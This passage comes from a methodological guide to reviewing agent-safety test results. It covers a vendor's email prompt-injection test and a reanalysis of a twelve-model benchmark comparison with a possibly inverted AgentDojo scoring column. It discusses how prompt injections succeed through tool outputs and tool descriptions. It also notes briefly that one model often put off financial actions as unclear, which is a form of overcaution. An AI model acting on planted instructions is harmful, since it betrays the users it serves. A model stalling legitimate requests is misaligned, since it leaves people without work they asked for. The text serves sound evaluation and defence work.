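The interval leaves out the uncertainty from estimating the judge's sensitivity (0.60) on 50 transcripts. Including it would widen the margin by only about 3%, if the judge is as accurate on these runs as it was on those transcripts.

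This example shows how faults add up. Suppose a customer will accept an attack success rate of up to 6%. The upper end of the interval would be 4.6% if the reviewer corrected only for the impossible tasks, 5.8% if only for the judge, and 5.0% if only for the repeated runs. Each figure is below 6%, so each fault alone would seem to need only disclosure. Correcting for all three raises the upper end to 11.1%, which is above the customer's limit.

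The testers wrote the 120 planted attack lines before they knew how the agent's defence worked, and they never revised them. No calculation can correct for this. The vendor could have added new attacks to its fixed list, as CAISI did when it added attacks developed by red teams to AgentDojo's stock ones.

The testers also planted every line in an email, although "prompt injections" can arrive by other routes. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) ran 13 models on AgentDojo's tasks, placing identical attack text either in a tool's output or in its description, which the model reads to learn what the tool does. Attacks on Gemini-3-Flash succeeded 8.8% of the time through outputs and 74.6% through descriptions, while attacks on GPT-4.1 succeeded 54.9% of the time through outputs and 6.8% through descriptions. When the text moved, 35 of the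 78 pairs of models changed order by attack success rate.

Most models changed less. Testing tool outputs alone understated the higher of a model's two rates by a median of 1.4 percentage points. The office agent may therefore resist a poisoned tool description just as well, but the vendor has no evidence that it does.

None of these failures voids the result, since attacks could succeed and the scorer could detect them. The reviewer narrows the claim to this:

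> With this harness and these tools, prewritten attacks arriving by email succeed in about 4% of runs on tasks the agent can do. For similar tasks, the rate is probably between 2% and 11%.

The original 98% is at the favourable end of that range. The results support a claim that the agent resists at least 85% of such attacks, but they are inconclusive on a claim of at least 95%. They don't support any figure for attackers who revise their emails.

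The corrected rate over all 600 runs is 3.3% (20 runs), but it could rise if an update enabled the agent to do the other 30 tasks.

The vendor might offer to have people label all 450 runs. If they found the expected 20 successes, with the same correlation, the interval would shrink only to about 2% to 9%, because most of the uncertainty comes from having just 90 usable tasks. Adding more tasks would narrow it further, but only a test with adaptive attacks could support the broader claim.

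### Second review: twelve models on four benchmarks

Li and colleagues tested whether four agent-safety benchmarks rank models in the same order, and their study shows how a reviewer can handle a result that looks wrong. They gave twelve models 50 harmful requests from AgentHarm, 50 injection cases from InjecAgent and 50 from each of five AgentDojo task suites. For ODCV-Bench, they used scores its developers had released. In each column below, a higher figure means a less safe model.

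| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench | Sum of ranks | Sum with AgentDojo reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% | 19 | 11 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 4% | 50% | 0% | 36% | 17 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% | 20.5 | 12.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 100% | 0% | 45% | 29.5 | 21.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 6% | 55% | 0% | 33% | 18.5 | 22.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10% | 50% | 0% | 39% | 23 | 30 |
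| Minimax M2.7 | 12% | 89% | 0% | 35% | 25 | 25 |
| GLM-5.1 | 12% | 97% | 0% | 25% | 23.5 | 20.5 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 16% | 76% | 0% | 36% | 27 | 29 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20% | 97% | 0% | 30% | 27 | 24 |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% | 34 | 44 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | not completed | 92% | 42% | 16% | – | – |

They measured agreement with *Kendall's W*, which is 1 when every benchmark gives the same order and close to 0 when the orders have nothing in common. They report W = 0.10 (p = 0.94) and conclude that the rankings agree no more than random ones would.

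#### Recomputing the agreement

To calculate W, rank the models on each benchmark, giving tied models the average of their ranks, and add up each model's ranks. Then

W = 12*S* / [ *m*²(*n*³ − *n*) − *mT* ]

where *S* is the sum of squared differences between the models' rank sums and the average rank sum, *m* is the number of benchmarks and *n* the number of models. *T* corrects for ties by adding *t*³ − *t* for every group of *t* tied models.

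With Llama 4 Maverick left out, as in the original calculation, there are 11 models and the average rank sum is 24. From the table, *S* = 267 and *T* = 1,068, so

W = 12 × 267 / (16 × 1,320 − 4 × 1,068) = 0.19

with p about 0.67. This is higher than the published 0.10. Rounding in the table can't explain the whole gap, because breaking the ties it may have created in the least favourable way still gives 0.16. A different treatment of the ten models tied on InjecAgent might explain the rest. The disagreement makes no practical difference here, since neither value is evidence that the benchmarks agree.

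InjecAgent barely helps compare the models. Li and colleagues chose its harder "enhanced" attacks because the basic ones hardly ever worked on most of the models, but 10 of the 11 models still scored zero.

#### Three perfect scores

In the top rows, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro show 100% attack success on AgentDojo and 0% on InjecAgent. This is odd because both benchmarks plant instructions in the data that an agent reads.

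Li and colleagues noticed this. They explain that the three models are highly capable agents that follow all instructions, including planted ones, and that the scores reflect real vulnerability.

There is some support for this explanation. In the paper that introduced AgentDojo, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, because weaker ones often failed to carry out the attacker's task. The two benchmarks also work differently. InjecAgent gives the model a single piece of hostile data as if a tool had returned it, while an agent in AgentDojo chooses its own tools over several steps. The results of Sakib and colleagues show that changing where an attack enters can change a model's score by more than 60 percentage points.

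But a score of 100% is hard to believe. Debenedetti and colleagues gave attackers goals that take one to twenty steps, so each model would have had to complete every sampled goal, including the long ones, without resisting or making a mistake. In their own tests, attacks on the best-performing agents succeeded less than 25% of the time.

Li and colleagues also point out that the models ranked in much the same order on four of the AgentDojo suites. This shows that the scores are consistent, but not which end of the scale is safe, because the suites would agree just as well if the scores in all of them were reversed.

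#### What "security" means in the software

The AgentDojo figures may be reversed because Li and colleagues computed them as "1−security". That is correct if "security" is the share of attacks that the agent resisted. If it is the share that succeeded, the column shows resistance, and the three models with 100% are the safest in the table.

Both meanings are in use. In the original AgentDojo, the "security function" checks whether the attacker achieved their goal, so a positive result means the attack worked. Invariant Labs, a company whose staff helped build AgentDojo, describes security as whether an attacker can achieve their goal. *Render Before Reading* (2026), which tests a defence on AgentDojo, also says that the security check requires the agent to complete the attacker's goal.

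The setup in the twelve-model test matches the version in Inspect Evals, including the fifth suite and the option to leave out sandbox tasks. The documentation for that version defines security as "whether the agent avoided executing the attacker's malicious goal", but then adds "targeted attack success rate" in brackets, which is the opposite. *AgentThreatBench*, another benchmark in the same library, uses "security" to mean resistance. A reader can't tell from the descriptions alone whether the scorer records resistance or attack success.

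#### What other tests found

Results from other tests give some idea of which reading is more plausible. Gong and colleagues ran AgentDojo's fixed attacks on later models from several of the same developers. *IterInject* (2026), which presents a method for improving attacks, reports AgentDojo results for a MiniMax model and a GLM model, though perhaps not the same versions.

| Model in the twelve-model test | AgentDojo figure as printed | Figure if reversed | Attack success in another test |
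|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 0% | 0.7% for Claude Opus 5 (Gong and colleagues) |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 0% | At most 71% for GPT-5.4 (Sakib and colleagues) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 0% | 8.8% for Gemini-3-Flash (Sakib and colleagues) |
| GLM-5.1 | 97% | 3% | Under 17.5% for a GLM model (*IterInject*) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 97% | 3% | 1.5% for Kimi K3 (Gong and colleagues) |
| Minimax M2.7 | 89% | 11% | 16.1% for a MiniMax model (*IterInject*) |

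The 71% for GPT-5.4 is an upper limit, not a measurement. Sakib and colleagues report that attacks on the model succeeded at a rate 29.4 percentage points lower through tool outputs than through tool descriptions. The rate for tool descriptions can't exceed 100%, so the rate for tool outputs can't exceed 70.6%.

Most of these figures are much closer to the reversed column. Older evidence supports the same conclusion. The Inspect Evals version of AgentDojo recorded 8.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an earlier Anthropic model. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* describes a public contest in which 0.5% of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

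None of this is conclusive. Most of the comparisons use a different version of the model, and developers may have fixed a real weakness between versions. Sakib and colleagues planted their text in a tool that the attacker controlled, which isn't AgentDojo's usual setup. GPT-5.4 is also vulnerable to injection in general, since attacks in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* succeeded against it in 58–59% of cases. A reversed score of 0% would mean only that it resisted AgentDojo's stock attack.

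A model can also have a low attack success rate for reasons other than resisting the attack. In *Render Before Reading*, Claude Haiku 4.5 had an attack success rate of zero on AgentDojo under the default prompt, but the transcripts showed that it often put off financial actions because the request was unclear.

Llama 4 Maverick's row counts against a reversal. The model has by far the worst InjecAgent score, at 42%, and as printed it is also vulnerable on AgentDojo, at 92%. Reversing the column would cut the AgentDojo figure to 8% and create a new conflict between the two injection tests. The model might have been unable to complete the injected tasks, as was partly the case for the web agents in WASP, but that is only a guess without the transcripts.

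#### The verdict

The direction of the column affects the main conclusion. With AgentDojo reversed, *S* rises to 784 and

W = 12 × 784 / 16,848 = 0.56

with p about 0.013. The four benchmarks would then agree moderately well, and more than chance would readily explain. Grok 4.20 would be the least safe of the 11 models on all four, where the printed table makes it the safest on AgentDojo.

The reviewer should record the three perfect scores as an unresolved anomaly rather than an error, because the authors offer an explanation and no source shows what the scorer recorded. The claim that the four rankings agree no more than random rankings would is inconclusive until someone checks it.

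The results without AgentDojo still support the narrower claim that the choice of benchmark can reverse the order of two models. Llama 4 Maverick did much worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro on InjecAgent (42% against 0%) but much better on ODCV-Bench (16% against 45%), and the two models' 95% intervals don't overlap on either benchmark. Wang and colleagues also found such reversals with a different set of tests.

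This should take an afternoon to settle. The reviewer could ask for the transcripts of a few banking runs by Claude Opus 4.6 that scored 100% and see whether the attacker received any money. If the transcripts no longer exist, another test is to run a scripted agent that obeys every planted instruction through the same software and "1−security" calculation. That agent should score 100%, and a score of 0% would mean the column is inverted.
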